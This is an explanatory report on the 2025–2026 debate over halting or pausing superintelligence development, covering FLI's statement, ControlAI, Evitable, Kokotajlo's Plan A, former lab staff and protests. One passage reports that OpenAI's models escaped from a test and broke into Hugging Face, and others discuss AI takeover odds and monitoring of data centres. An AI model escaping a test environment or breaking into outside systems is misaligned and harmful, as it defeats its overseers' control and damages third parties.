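The sharpest public criticism came from Dean Ball, a policy writer who had helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan earlier that year. He thought the statement was silly and counterproductive. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called it a "Stop AI" letter. Mowshowitz found that odd because Krishnan does not expect even AGI any time soon, and if Krishnan is right, a prohibition on superintelligence would stop almost nothing for years.

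Tegmark defended the vagueness by comparing the statement to the campaign against child labour. He argued that people were right to demand a ban before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball replied that restrictions on child labour are far easier to implement, and that he and Tegmark disagree about the nature of intelligence.

Tegmark is right that people may demand a rule before lawyers have drafted it. But a law against superintelligence has to define something that does not exist yet, and by FLI's own account a mistake could be impossible to correct. By comparison, if a country sets the working age too low, inspectors can see the results and legislators can raise it.

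### Could anyone ever meet the conditions?

A reader of Mowshowitz's post asked whether any technology, "from fire to the printing press" to mobile phones, had ever met FLI's two criteria. The reader predicted that the prohibition would hold AI back more or less forever, or until a secret military project or a Chinese one made the ban pointless.

The public condition may be less demanding than this suggests, since most people bought cars and phones despite plenty of alarm about them. The scientific condition is harder to meet. Engineers broadly agree that airliners are safe, but they learned this from decades of flights and crashes, and FLI wants the agreement before anyone builds the first superintelligence. Scientists would have to rely on evidence from weaker systems, and Yudkowsky and Shlegeris could not agree on whether lessons from those systems would carry over.

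Ball objected most to this part of the text. He worried about waiting "until proven safe" because he could not see how existing research could continue under such a rule. He said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had written only that nobody should ever build superintelligence. His objection surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed that FLI added the clause as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

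Ball's preference makes some sense, though it looks strange. A ban with a safety test needs someone to run the test and decide which research may continue in the meantime, while a declaration that something should never happen can remain a moral statement. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball would have objected to "never" as well.

Ball's phrase is also stricter than the statement, which requires consensus but doesn't mention proof. Simeon, a participant in the exchange, thought developers can prove safety before they build. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and would settle for reducing the risk to an acceptable level, as people do with most other things. The statement allows for that, since scientists can agree that something is safe enough without proof.

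### Who would enforce it?

Ball wrote that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". His main argument was that global coordination would require an organisation strong enough to stop everyone, and he thought such an organisation would have essentially unchecked power. Without that coordination, he argued, someone would build superintelligence soon after it became technically possible.

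The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people can usefully declare a goal before they have a plan, because once everyone knows how many others share the goal, they can work out the details together. FLI likewise wrote in its paragraph of context that it wanted to "create common knowledge" of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence. The Center for AI Safety had introduced its 2023 extinction statement in almost the same words. Alexander also questioned Ball's assumptions about how a prohibition would work, and asked why even Ball's version would be worse than doing nothing. Ball somewhat grudgingly accepted a comparison with the movement to abolish slavery.

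Simeon argued that countries already ban technologies they consider unsafe without centralising power, and that Ball had imagined a needlessly centralised version of a ban. Mowshowitz added that if the only choices really were a powerful enforcer or building superintelligence as soon as possible, building it that fast was not a nice policy to sign either.

These replies show that Ball had not ruled out better designs, but not that one exists. The draft treaty that MIRI's governance team published a month later is the most detailed attempt at one, and it partly supports his argument. Under the treaty, neither the United States nor China would have unchecked power over the other, but together they would have a great deal of power over everyone else. A prohibition limited to superintelligence might need less extensive controls than MIRI's halt, though its supporters would have to show how.

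Ball said he would rather work on practical, incremental measures. In a separate discussion of AI bills at about the same time, he warned that confrontational campaigning can alienate people who might otherwise have supported AI safety. Mowshowitz welcomed the incremental work but did not expect it to be enough, and he saw no reason a public declaration should interfere with it.

The declaration of March 2026 partly answers the complaint about mechanism. Besides the clause on superintelligence, its supporters want developers to keep a working off switch in powerful systems and to build nothing that can replicate itself, improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. They also want independent overseers to review highly autonomous systems before development starts and to have the authority to forbid them. An inspector could more easily check whether a system can copy itself or rewrite its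 own code than whether it will outperform all humans. The supporters still do not say which government would appoint the inspectors, or what would happen if a country refused to let them in.

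## Which other AI safety organisations back a halt, and which do not?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had wanted a ban on superintelligence for more than a year before it published the October 2025 statement. Like MIRI, it had started with research. Some of the people behind ControlAI and Evitable, two newer groups that campaign for a halt, had also started with research.

### The Future of Life Institute

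In 2015 FLI ran a grant programme for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reported that FLI had picked 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million. Most of the money came from Elon Musk, and Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended $1,186,000. One of the projects was at MIRI. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of FLI, compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where the first challenge is acceleration and the next is steering, and the grants were for work on steering.

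The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first asked for a stop in its 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause. *Our Position on AI* (May 2024) goes much further, supporting a pause on frontier AI experiments and a moratorium on superintelligence "for at least 15 years". Even after that, developers would need provable safety guarantees, and people around the world would have to consent through some process of global deliberation.

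The October 2025 statement was milder than FLI's own policy. It set no minimum period and required scientific consensus instead of provable guarantees, presumably because FLI wanted a text that many people could sign. Dean Ball's complaint about waiting "until proven safe" fits FLI's 2024 position better than the statement he was criticising.

FLI has kept looking for allies. More than 900 people and 313 organisations have signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, whose clause on superintelligence is nearly identical to the one in the October statement. The signatories include Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who had not signed the October statement. When Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the world should have the option of pausing, FLI's president, Anthony Aguirre, said in the institute's *Statement* (2026) that the labs' growing recognition of the need to slow down "should give everyone hope".

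In September, during a week when world leaders discussed AI at the UN, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, said that every country should immediately do four things:

- license AI systems before development and again before release, with companies guaranteeing that they are safe and controllable
- make AI companies liable for harm, and their executives criminally liable if the harm is significant
- halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, "in particular recursive self-improvement"
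- shut companies out of the market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements

Only the third item is called a halt, but the first might have the same effect. FLI thinks nobody knows how to control smarter-than-human AI. If that is right, no company could honestly give the guarantee and no regulator could license the work. Each country could adopt these rules alone, unlike MIRI's treaty. Four days later FLI's policy director, Mark Brakel, put the demand about recursive self-improvement more mildly, calling for pressure on companies to "limit" its use.

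### Conjecture and ControlAI

Conjecture (2022) introduced itself as a London start-up, founded by Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour, that would "scale alignment research" and sell products to pay for it. Its backers included Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In February 2023 Conjecture made "cognitive emulation" its main safety proposal, which meant building systems whose limits people could predict. It considered this far simpler than building an aligned AGI directly.

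Conjecture's founders also turned to politics. Leahy and Alfour wrote *The Compendium*, a collection of arguments about the race to AGI and how to avoid a catastrophe, with Andrea Miotti and two others. Miotti founded and runs the campaign group ControlAI, and Alfour helped write its current plan. Conjecture remained separate from ControlAI and was still publishing a technical roadmap in December 2024. The demand for a prohibition comes from ControlAI.

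In April 2026, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour wrote in *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget* that averting extinction requires an international prohibition on developing artificial superintelligence (ASI). They want to achieve this by explaining the risk to officials and the public. They estimated that about $50 million a year, seven times what MIRI spent in 2025, would give them "a concrete chance" of success within a few years. The plan's title on the Alignment Forum put that chance at 10%. The estimate deserves some suspicion because it comes from the people asking for the money, though 10% is a modest claim.

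In the discussion under *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one reader raised an objection based on "mistake vs conflict theory". Mistake theorists think people disagree about politics because some are misinformed, while conflict theorists think people want different things. ControlAI's plan relies heavily on the first view. Altman and Amodei don't fit that view well, because both signed the extinction statement and then kept building AI. Legislators may be easier to persuade, since few have a fortune or a career at stake in frontier AI.

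ControlAI's *About Us* says that the group has drafted bills for Britain and the United States, and its American arm is a type of nonprofit that can lobby much more freely than a charity. Miotti has announced the first American bill to ban superintelligence, presumably the one that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. A critic called ControlAI's leaders "quite consistently deceptive" in how they present existential risk. Miotti replied that they had talked openly about extinction for years, and cited his 2023 op-ed in TIME.

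ControlAI wants countries to prevent anyone, anywhere, from creating superintelligence, and its campaign page gives no test that would end the prohibition. Some of the supporters quoted there ask for less. Stuart Russell calls for "effective regulation that reduces the risk to an acceptable level", the same reason he had given for signing the FLI statement.

### David Krueger and Evitable

David Krueger already feared that AI could kill everyone when he entered the field, so he mostly changed his mind about how to respond. He told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he discovered deep learning in 2012 through Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures. He went to study under Yoshua Bengio, hoping that the experts would have good reasons not to worry, and found that nobody was really thinking about the problem. Researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers.

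He became a professor at Cambridge, and in 2023 he initiated the extinction statement that the Center for AI Safety published. He hoped governments would react more strongly than they did. He then joined the founding team of the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, but left in early 2024 after about six months. He told Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he left mainly because he could not go on speaking to the public and because the institute's technical research and safety testing did not seem adequate to the risk. He thinks such tests can show that a system is dangerous but never that it is safe.

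Krueger, by then a professor in Montreal, launched Evitable in late 2025 with the essay *AI is not inevitable*. Evitable argues for "an indefinite AI pause". It says governments could enforce the pause by agreeing to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them.

This is harsher than MIRI's draft treaty, which would let owners keep their chips, subject to inspection, and let people keep using existing AI. Krueger would leave consumer electronics alone, but there would be "no more AI computers", so most of today's AI services would presumably have to close. He told the Canadian committee that there might be ways to stop the race that required less sacrifice, but that this sacrifice was worth making if necessary.

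Krueger expects that removing AI hardware would require much less surveillance. He sees three options for governments: let everyone use AI as they like and hope for the best, watch what everyone does on every computer, or remove the hardware. Mattila, who interviewed him as a sceptic, worried that a halt would give governments extraordinary power over information and private companies. Krueger shares that worry about the second option, which he calls "lock it down", and offers the third as the way to avoid it. His answer is fair for private computers, but inspectors would still have to search for hidden chips and secret factories, and published models small enough for a home computer would stay in use.

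Krueger's wording varies with the audience. He asked the Canadian committee for action "to slow or pause AI development internationally". In September 2026, after Amodei had called for slower progress, Krueger said that slowing down would not be enough (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*).

In its early funding appeal, Evitable reported $40,000 in tentative commitments from private donors and said it expected to approach FLI and two grant-makers, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund. It wanted to turn the 2026 US midterm elections into a "referendum" on whether frontier AI development should continue.

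### A forecasting group that moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 report forecasting how AI might go disastrously wrong, proposed in July 2026 that superintelligence be delayed until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), its researchers thought people could not prevent superintelligence but could slow it down until the world was ready.

By December the group wanted to stop first and negotiate afterwards. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wrote that the best course was to "pause AI R&D as soon as possible", to gain time and show China that the United States was serious. Lifland argued that the US should then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race, American developers should resume as slowly as they could without losing. This falls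 short of a halt because Lifland sets out in advance the conditions for resuming development. But it does call for stopping immediately, unlike the July proposal, at least as Axios described it.

### Organisations that have stopped short

In October 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported FLI's call for a prohibition, but that is not an endorsement. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research has argued against relying on a ban, though he was speaking for himself.

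When organisations that test models are silent about a halt, that is weak evidence of what their staff believe. Krueger, for example, wanted an international stop while he worked in government, but could not campaign for one from inside the institute. Funders' views are also hard to infer. Open Philanthropy's 2015 grant paid for research, and doesn't show what the organisation now thinks of a halt.

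Much of the testing supports a different plan, responsible scaling, in which a lab promises to pause if tests find dangers it cannot yet handle. In its 2024 position, FLI criticised this as a voluntary pause "under intense competitive pressure, after danger is manifest".

Anthropic does a lot of safety research while building frontier AI, and its position shifted in 2026. In a June essay, it said it expected to slow down or pause if its rivals verifiably did. On 12 September, Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve, a line the campaign group Irreplaceable now quotes in its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* to recruit protesters. But on 30 November, in a passage Lifland quotes, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. He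 added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. This is hard to reconcile with the June essay, unless Amodei thinks the other labs will never agree.

### Would calling for a halt backfire?

One worry is that if people demand a stop before the danger is visible and nothing terrible happens, officials may not listen the next time. People mocked the 2023 pause letter for a long time, which lends this worry some support.

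Evitable acknowledged in its funding appeal that its work might polarise the debate along party lines or damage the reputation of the whole AI safety community. It promised to avoid politically coded language and seek political balance in its hiring and funding. In October 2026 it was nevertheless a partner in Irreplaceable's national walkout, alongside the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement and Schools Drop ICE. Those allies bring members, but they will not make Republicans see a halt as non-partisan.

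Krueger argues against waiting because an international agreement takes time to negotiate. He told the Canadian committee that superintelligence was about five years away if nobody acted, and that the world could not wait for proof that it was imminent. Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks her colleagues worry too much about overregulation. She argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026) that the stakes of regulating AI too much are minuscule compared with those of regulating it too little, and that involving the public is not very dangerous. She is probably right about the stakes if the risk is anywhere near what she fears, but that doesn't answer the objection that an early campaign could make a later stop less likely.

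The objection that it is too early to call for a halt has lost some force since 2023. In the week of Aguirre's statement, 22 countries declared that AI must stay under human control, and the UN secretary-general called for "responsible pacing". But Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI that same week, and no halt can work without the United States.

PauseAI has replied to a blunter version of this worry, that no movement could overcome the incentives of industry and governments in time. It thinks a movement for a global pause is achievable and "probably decisive". This forecast comes from people who have staked their work on it, and so does the pessimism of many who chose to work with the labs.

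The fear that a compute overhang would cause a sudden jump when development resumes applies to algorithms as well as chips. Krueger's plan would destroy the chips and the means of making more. MIRI's plan deals with chips less completely, since factories could keep producing them and governments would have to guard a growing stock. Better algorithms are a problem for both plans. MIRI wants to ban the relevant research. Removing the hardware, as Krueger proposes, would not stop people from thinking of better algorithms, though they would have few machines to test them on.

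Some opponents fear that the restart would be too slow rather than too fast. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a pseudonymous LessWrong post, wolajacy (2026) argues that recent progress depends on a surge of investment, and that a pause would frighten investors and bring on an "AI winter" from which the field might not recover. The two objections conflict because they depend on what investors do. If investors leave, few new chips will accumulate and the restart will probably be slow, whereas a restart that is too fast is a danger only if they stay. Grace finds the fear of never restarting a little crazy, and compares it to a person on fire refusing to be put out in case they can never get warm again.

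Krueger's case suggests that campaigning for a halt can lose someone a job inside government. Groups outside government seem to risk less access to policymakers. FLI was advising lawmakers in the US and the EU while it supported a moratorium, and a former British defence secretary, Lord Browne, backs ControlAI's campaign. Evaluators may risk more with the labs, because they depend on them for early access to new models, and a company has little reason to invite in people who want its main project banned. Krueger would reply that this access is worth less than it seems, because the tests it allows cannot show that a model is safe. Someone who thinks the tests catch real problems will consider losing access much more serious.

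Some also fear that careful developers would fall behind careless ones. Amodei cites the prospect of authoritarian states winning as a reason not to pause. Lifland accepts part of the fear about falling behind, since he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China. He concludes that the US needs a deal with China, and that pausing first would help to get one.

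Scott Alexander, who had defended the FLI statement, argued in autumn 2026 against labs pausing on their own. Geoffrey Irving, an alignment researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, replied in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) that Alexander had attacked a weak version of the idea. In Irving's version, the lab would move its researchers to alignment and products instead of firing them, and would resume training if nobody else stopped. The lab could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than agreeing on a definition with competitors.

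Irving also doubts that a conditional pause is an easier request. A company that promises such a pause has to judge from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals have really stopped, and companies rarely act on such evidence. But under his own plan, a lab would say it will resume if nobody follows, which gives its rivals a reason to wait.

Aguirre's demand that countries exclude unsafe companies from their markets would help a careful company that was losing customers to a careless one. It would do less to restrain a government that builds AI for its own army, because that government doesn't need foreign customers.

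## Which former lab employees have called for a halt or joined protests?

Geoffrey Irving, who defended the idea of a lab pausing on its own, had worked at two frontier labs. Former employees' views carry extra weight because they have seen how the labs make decisions. But leaving a lab is weak evidence that someone supports a halt. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had come second to products, and joined Anthropic to continue his alignment research. Ilya Sutskever left the same month and founded Safe Superintelligence, a company that aims to build superintelligence safely. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired, wrote a long essay urging the United States to reach superintelligence before China.

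The table lists some of the former employees who have warned most prominently about AI. The first three signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, while the others asked for weaker measures or made no specific demand.

| Person | Where they worked | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2022 to 2024 | Prohibition until conditions are met; later a slowdown agreed with China |
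| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, until May 2023 | Prohibition until conditions are met |
| Jeffrey Ladish | Anthropic, on security | Prohibition until conditions are met |
| William Saunders | OpenAI, until early 2024 | Outside testing and protection for whistleblowers |
| Steven Adler | OpenAI, until late 2024 | Safety regulation |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, until February 2026 | No specific policy |

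Saunders told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that he had lost faith in OpenAI to make responsible decisions about AGI on its own. He wanted outsiders to test advanced models and the law to protect employees who report dangers. Adler announced his departure in January 2025, writing that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". He called the race to AGI "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" and hoped that labs would be candid about the regulation needed to stop it. Adler's complaint is about speed, and someone with that concern could support anything from pacing tools to a halt.

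Sharma had led a research team at Anthropic that worked on safeguards against misuse. In his public resignation letter he wrote that "the world is in peril", but he blamed a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He also wrote about how hard it is to let one's values govern one's actions, and he planned to study poetry. As far as press reports show, he didn't ask Anthropic or any government to halt AI development. Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic later that year, told CBS News that the uncontrolled development of AI could kill everyone (*Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*, 2026).

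### Daniel Kokotajlo's path from OpenAI

Kokotajlo has explained in far more detail than the others what he thinks should happen. *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*, an encyclopedia entry, describes him as a former philosophy doctoral student who joined OpenAI's governance division in 2022. Part of his job was to forecast the future of AI. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, his opening statement to a Senate subcommittee, Kokotajlo (2026) said he resigned because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly and because he wanted to speak more freely.

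OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although the shares made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after the press reported it. Kokotajlo then helped organise the 2024 employees' letter that Hinton endorsed, which did not ask anyone to stop building AI.

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month account of how the next few years might go. In it, companies automate AI research in 2027, and the resulting systems improve themselves until they are superintelligent. In one ending the AI wipes out humanity, and in the other a small group of people gains permanent control. Millions of people read it, including Vice President JD Vance, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the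 ending*. *AI 2027* was a forecast, so it did not recommend a way to avoid the disaster it described. Six months after publishing it, Kokotajlo signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition.

### What Plan A proposes

The recommendation came on 9 July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A". Kokotajlo runs the project, but another of the six authors, Thomas Larsen, led the work. In this scenario the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a consultant's guide to the scenario, describes these stages:

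1. In 2029 the two countries make a deal. Owners of large data centres and chip factories declare what they have, and inspectors check. All new training stops while engineers install devices that can tell whether a data centre is training a model or only running one.
2. In 2030 research resumes at a slower pace and almost entirely in public.
3. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, governments stop further progress again. Researchers use these systems to work on alignment.
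4. In 2040, regulators gradually allow development to continue towards superintelligence.

The plan includes a short compulsory pause and a second stop that is closer to a ban until conditions are met. According to 80,000 Hours, the second stop could continue indefinitely if alignment remained unsolved. Axios summarized the proposal as slowing everything down, which Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, called technically accurate but easy to misinterpret. Even the slow version would be very fast by ordinary standards. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans still have paid work by 2036 or 2037.

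Publishing the research is the most unusual part of the plan. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that companies would do all new training in data centres with inspectors from several countries, who would log and publish what happens there. Customer conversations would stay private and run in separate data centres, where the connections between chips would be too slow for efficient training. He hopes that outside scientists would then spot dangerous methods without relying on a regulator, who might lack expertise or be beholden to a company. Publication would also help companies in other countries catch up, which he wants because he fears that one company or president could end up controlling all the most capable AI.

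The deal could also break down, and by then the world would have many more chips than when the deal began. Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies takeoff speed, calls this accumulated hardware "dry tinder". Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times faster, so a hundred times as much makes it roughly ten times faster. If getting from automated research to superintelligence would have taken a year before the deal, it would take about five weeks after a breakdown with a hundred times the compute.

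The proposed solution is "mutually assured compute destruction". China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so each could destroy the other's machines without attacking the other's territory. If the deal failed, both would be back to roughly the chips they started with. This addresses the compute overhang more directly than MIRI's draft treaty does. But each country would have to put its most valuable machines within reach of its main rival, and Canada and Mongolia would have to accept becoming targets.

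### Why didn't Kokotajlo's group recommend a halt?

The scenario also describes a "Plan S", which would shut down AI development. It treats that plan sympathetically and says it might even be better than its own proposal, Plan A. It acknowledges that a shutdown is simpler, so regulators who don't understand AI well would find it harder to get wrong. But it says even a good shutdown agreement would probably collapse within about a decade. By then researchers would have learned less about alignment than under Plan A, because they would have had only old models to study.

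MIRI wants a halt because it thinks alignment will take a very long time, while Kokotajlo's group prefers a managed slowdown because it thinks no halt would last that long. Scott Alexander, who rewrote parts of the scenario, likewise considers going too slowly the main danger. He points out that US-Russian nuclear arms agreements lasted decades but have now lapsed, and that the 2015 Iran deal barely survived two years. If those precedents count against an eleven-year plan, they count even more against a halt meant to last several decades.

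The groups also disagree about who could solve alignment. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a decade would probably not be enough if humans did all the research. He thinks a billion trustworthy AIs, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, might manage it in a few years. Bensinger of MIRI expects AIs weaker than superintelligence to make basically no progress. If he is right, Plan A would bring the world to the edge of superintelligence in 2035, and waiting there would achieve very little.

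MIRI's treaty would forbid scientists to publish certain discoveries, whereas Plan A would require companies to publish nearly everything. Commenters on LessWrong worried that someone would use the published work to find an algorithm that needs far less computing power, perhaps little enough to run outside the monitored data centres. The plan's defenders replied that most algorithmic advances work only at large scale, and that companies would have less reason to look for breakthroughs they could not keep secret. The first reply could turn out to be false, and the plan has no good way to take back an algorithm once everyone has it.

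Another commenter proposed dismantling the chip industry, much as Krueger has. A defender of Plan A conceded that this might be as good or better. The drawback is that a secret project with 100,000 chips might pull far ahead if everyone else had stopped, whereas it would matter little if they were still advancing.

### How likely does he think each path is?

The authors don't expect governments to follow their advice. Hamamoto collected the odds that five of them published for what the United States will actually do, along with Eli Lifland's estimate of how each path would turn out:

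| Path | Odds that it happens, range across five authors | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A: a verified slowdown agreed with China | 3–15% | 72% |
| Plan B: sabotage China's AI and use the extra time for safety | 8–15% | 50% |
| Plan C+: slow American labs by regulation | 8–25% | 45% |
| Plan C: the leading lab gives up some of its lead | 10–20% | 40% |
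| Plan D: race at nearly full speed | 25–50% | 25% |
| Plan S: an indefinite halt | Counted under "other" | No estimate in the comparison |

Kokotajlo gives Plan D a 30% chance and, like the other four, considers it the most likely path. He is much more pessimistic than Lifland about its outcome, and gives it only a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover. Multiplying 30% by 90% gives a 27% chance that the United States races and AI takes over, before counting the other paths. He puts the chance of a takeover under Plan C at roughly 70%. Ryan Greenblatt, another author who agrees on the recommendation, puts it at about 20%.

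80,000 Hours reports slightly better odds, 5–20%, for Plan A "or something like it". In the same interview, Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even under Plan A. That is more optimistic than the plan's published estimates, which imply a 19–30% risk of takeover, though he may have been assuming that governments carry out the plan well. By early August he had changed his estimate of how likely policymakers were to adopt the plan, presumably upward, since he found the lab employees' July request for pacing tools very encouraging.

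All these figures are rough guesses, and Lifland wrote that he was not at all confident in his. The economic forecasts are easier to dispute. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, doubted that any realistic economy could grow by 50% in a single year, as it does in the scenario. Kokotajlo said he published an unlikely plan because it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to an audience that probably won't listen.

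### What he asked the Senate for

Kokotajlo now thinks the scenario is wrong to have almost nothing important happen until the deal with China. He told Lawfare that the United States should probably regulate its own companies first, because voters already want regulation whatever China does, and China might be more willing to join a system that was already working. In August his group listed some options for American regulation, including a temporary pause on improving frontier models.

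Kokotajlo left that option out of the short statement he read to senators on 30 September. He made two requests, the first for far more openness about what happens inside AI companies. That July, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kokotajlo complained that outside investigators got only six days on OpenAI's premises and could examine only one of several such incidents.

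The second was to move computing power away from automating AI research. Kokotajlo cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend about half their compute on research and development, and suggested 10% as an example of a better figure. By his rule of thumb, a fivefold cut would slow research to a little under half its present speed. That would be a large slowdown, but it counts as pacing and falls well short of the prohibition he had endorsed a year earlier. He probably hasn't changed his mind about the danger, since he still put the chance that companies fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He seems to have asked politicians for something they might do, as Krueger did before the Canadian committee.

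### The protests

Most of the people who took these demands to the labs' offices were not former employees. In September 2025 the activist Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office. A few days later Michaël Trazzi began one outside Google DeepMind in London. Trazzi had done AI safety research and made a documentary about a California AI safety bill, but he had never worked at a frontier lab. He wanted Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if the other leading companies agreed to do the same. At Davos four months later, Hassabis said he would be open to something similar, although there is no evidence that the hunger strike persuaded him.

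Stop The AI Race, the group behind the San Francisco marches, wants the head of every leading lab to promise a conditional pause, a demand that grew out of Trazzi's. By most counts, about 200 people marched on 21 March 2026, and the announced speakers included Nate Soares of MIRI. A similar number marched on 11 July from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with speeches planned at all three.

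Other groups then protested in different ways. On 10 August, about 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours before being removed (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). On 17 September, about two dozen people rallied outside Dreamforce, a large software conference in San Francisco (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*).

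The walkout of 20 October was far more widespread. Irreplaceable, which climate activists, civil rights leaders and national labour unions had founded that summer, organised rallies in 50 American cities and on college campuses. It wanted AI development to pause so that the public and Congress could set rules. In San Francisco, only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office, where Max Blair of Stop The AI Race spoke alongside an organiser from Irreplaceable. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026) recorded signs there reading "We Didn’t Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Many of the safety campaigners' new allies were protesting about water and corporate power.

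AFP's *'We don’t want to die'* (2026) reports that around a hundred people protested outside Anthropic's offices on 19 November, the day the company went public, against the race for more powerful models. Police made arrests that day. Four days later, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike at Anthropic's headquarters. His sign called on the company to stop doing a "really stupid idea", apparently a play on RSI, short for recursive self-improvement. He was still there on 2 December, his tenth day without food.

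None of the San Francisco protests drew more than a few hundred people. The two marches were on Saturdays and the smaller protests on working days, so the lower autumn turnout doesn't necessarily mean support was falling, but it isn't evidence of a growing mass movement either. Joining the July march doesn't show that someone wanted a halt, because the organisers were asking for a conditional pause.

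### Should safety researchers join?

Before the July march, a supporter posted an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum to people in the Bay Area, including employees of the companies on the route. It answered the worries its author expected them to have:

- **Career damage.** A lab is unlikely to reject someone for attending a protest. The appeal made an exception for people who have strong evidence that their usefulness depends on one particular job and that the employer would turn them away.
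- **Disloyalty.** The labs had already said in principle that they might stop together, so an employee who marched would be supporting a goal the company claimed to share.
- **Being identified.** California law gives employees some protection for political activity, and ten colleagues who came together would attract less attention individually than one who came alone.
- **Hypocrisy.** Nurses and artists can't say that they are building this technology and still want it to slow down. An employee can, and that makes their presence a stronger signal.
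- **Radical company.** Some marchers would shout slogans that researchers disliked. If everyone who wanted a more careful message stayed at home, the slogans would be all that anyone heard.

The point about disloyalty holds only because the demand was conditional. An employee who marched for MIRI's halt would be asking governments to end their employer's main business. The answer about careers is less reassuring, because the person who gave it could not know how the labs would react, and the exception might cover many of the labs' safety researchers.

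The appeal also cited research on whether protest works. Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied campaigns between 1900 and 2006 and found that nonviolent ones succeeded about twice as often as violent ones. Most of those campaigns tried to overthrow governments or expel occupiers, so they are a poor comparison for a campaign to change what a few companies build. Chenoweth also found that movements rarely fail once 3.5% of the population takes part, which in the United States would be about 12 million people. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci gives a more relevant warning, that social media lets organisers gather a crowd quickly, before they have built an organisation that can follow it up.

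One person who replied had been reluctant to attend protests by PauseAI's British branch because they feared angry crowds and having to defend proposals they weren't sure about. They went anyway and found some slogans too simple, but they met people whose work they respected and had detailed conversations with passers-by.

The organisers also had to distance themselves from violence, because someone had attacked Sam Altman's home three months before the march. The July appeal opened with a promise that the event would be legal and nonviolent, with a police escort throughout. The promise probably mattered to researchers who were already nervous about being seen there.

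By December the argument had turned to riskier methods. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026), an article for the local news site Mission Local, described a gap between how urgently AI safety advocates talk and how willing they are to take drastic measures. The gap is real, but it is weak evidence that they don't believe their own warnings, because someone can expect a catastrophe and still doubt that going on hunger strike outside Anthropic or blocking its doors would make one less likely. Many advocates also have friends at Anthropic or hope to work there.

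## How much support is there among researchers still working in AI?

People who still work at the frontier labs have mostly asked for less than a halt. Their largest joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, came out on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face. Its signers ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

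They write that the leading labs think they could be close to automating AI research. Progress might then speed up until nobody can understand or control the resulting systems, so the world may need the option of buying time. But competition discourages anyone from slowing down alone, and nobody has yet built the means to coordinate a slowdown.

As Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the signers want mechanisms for coordinating later, so someone who thinks it is too early to use them can still sign.

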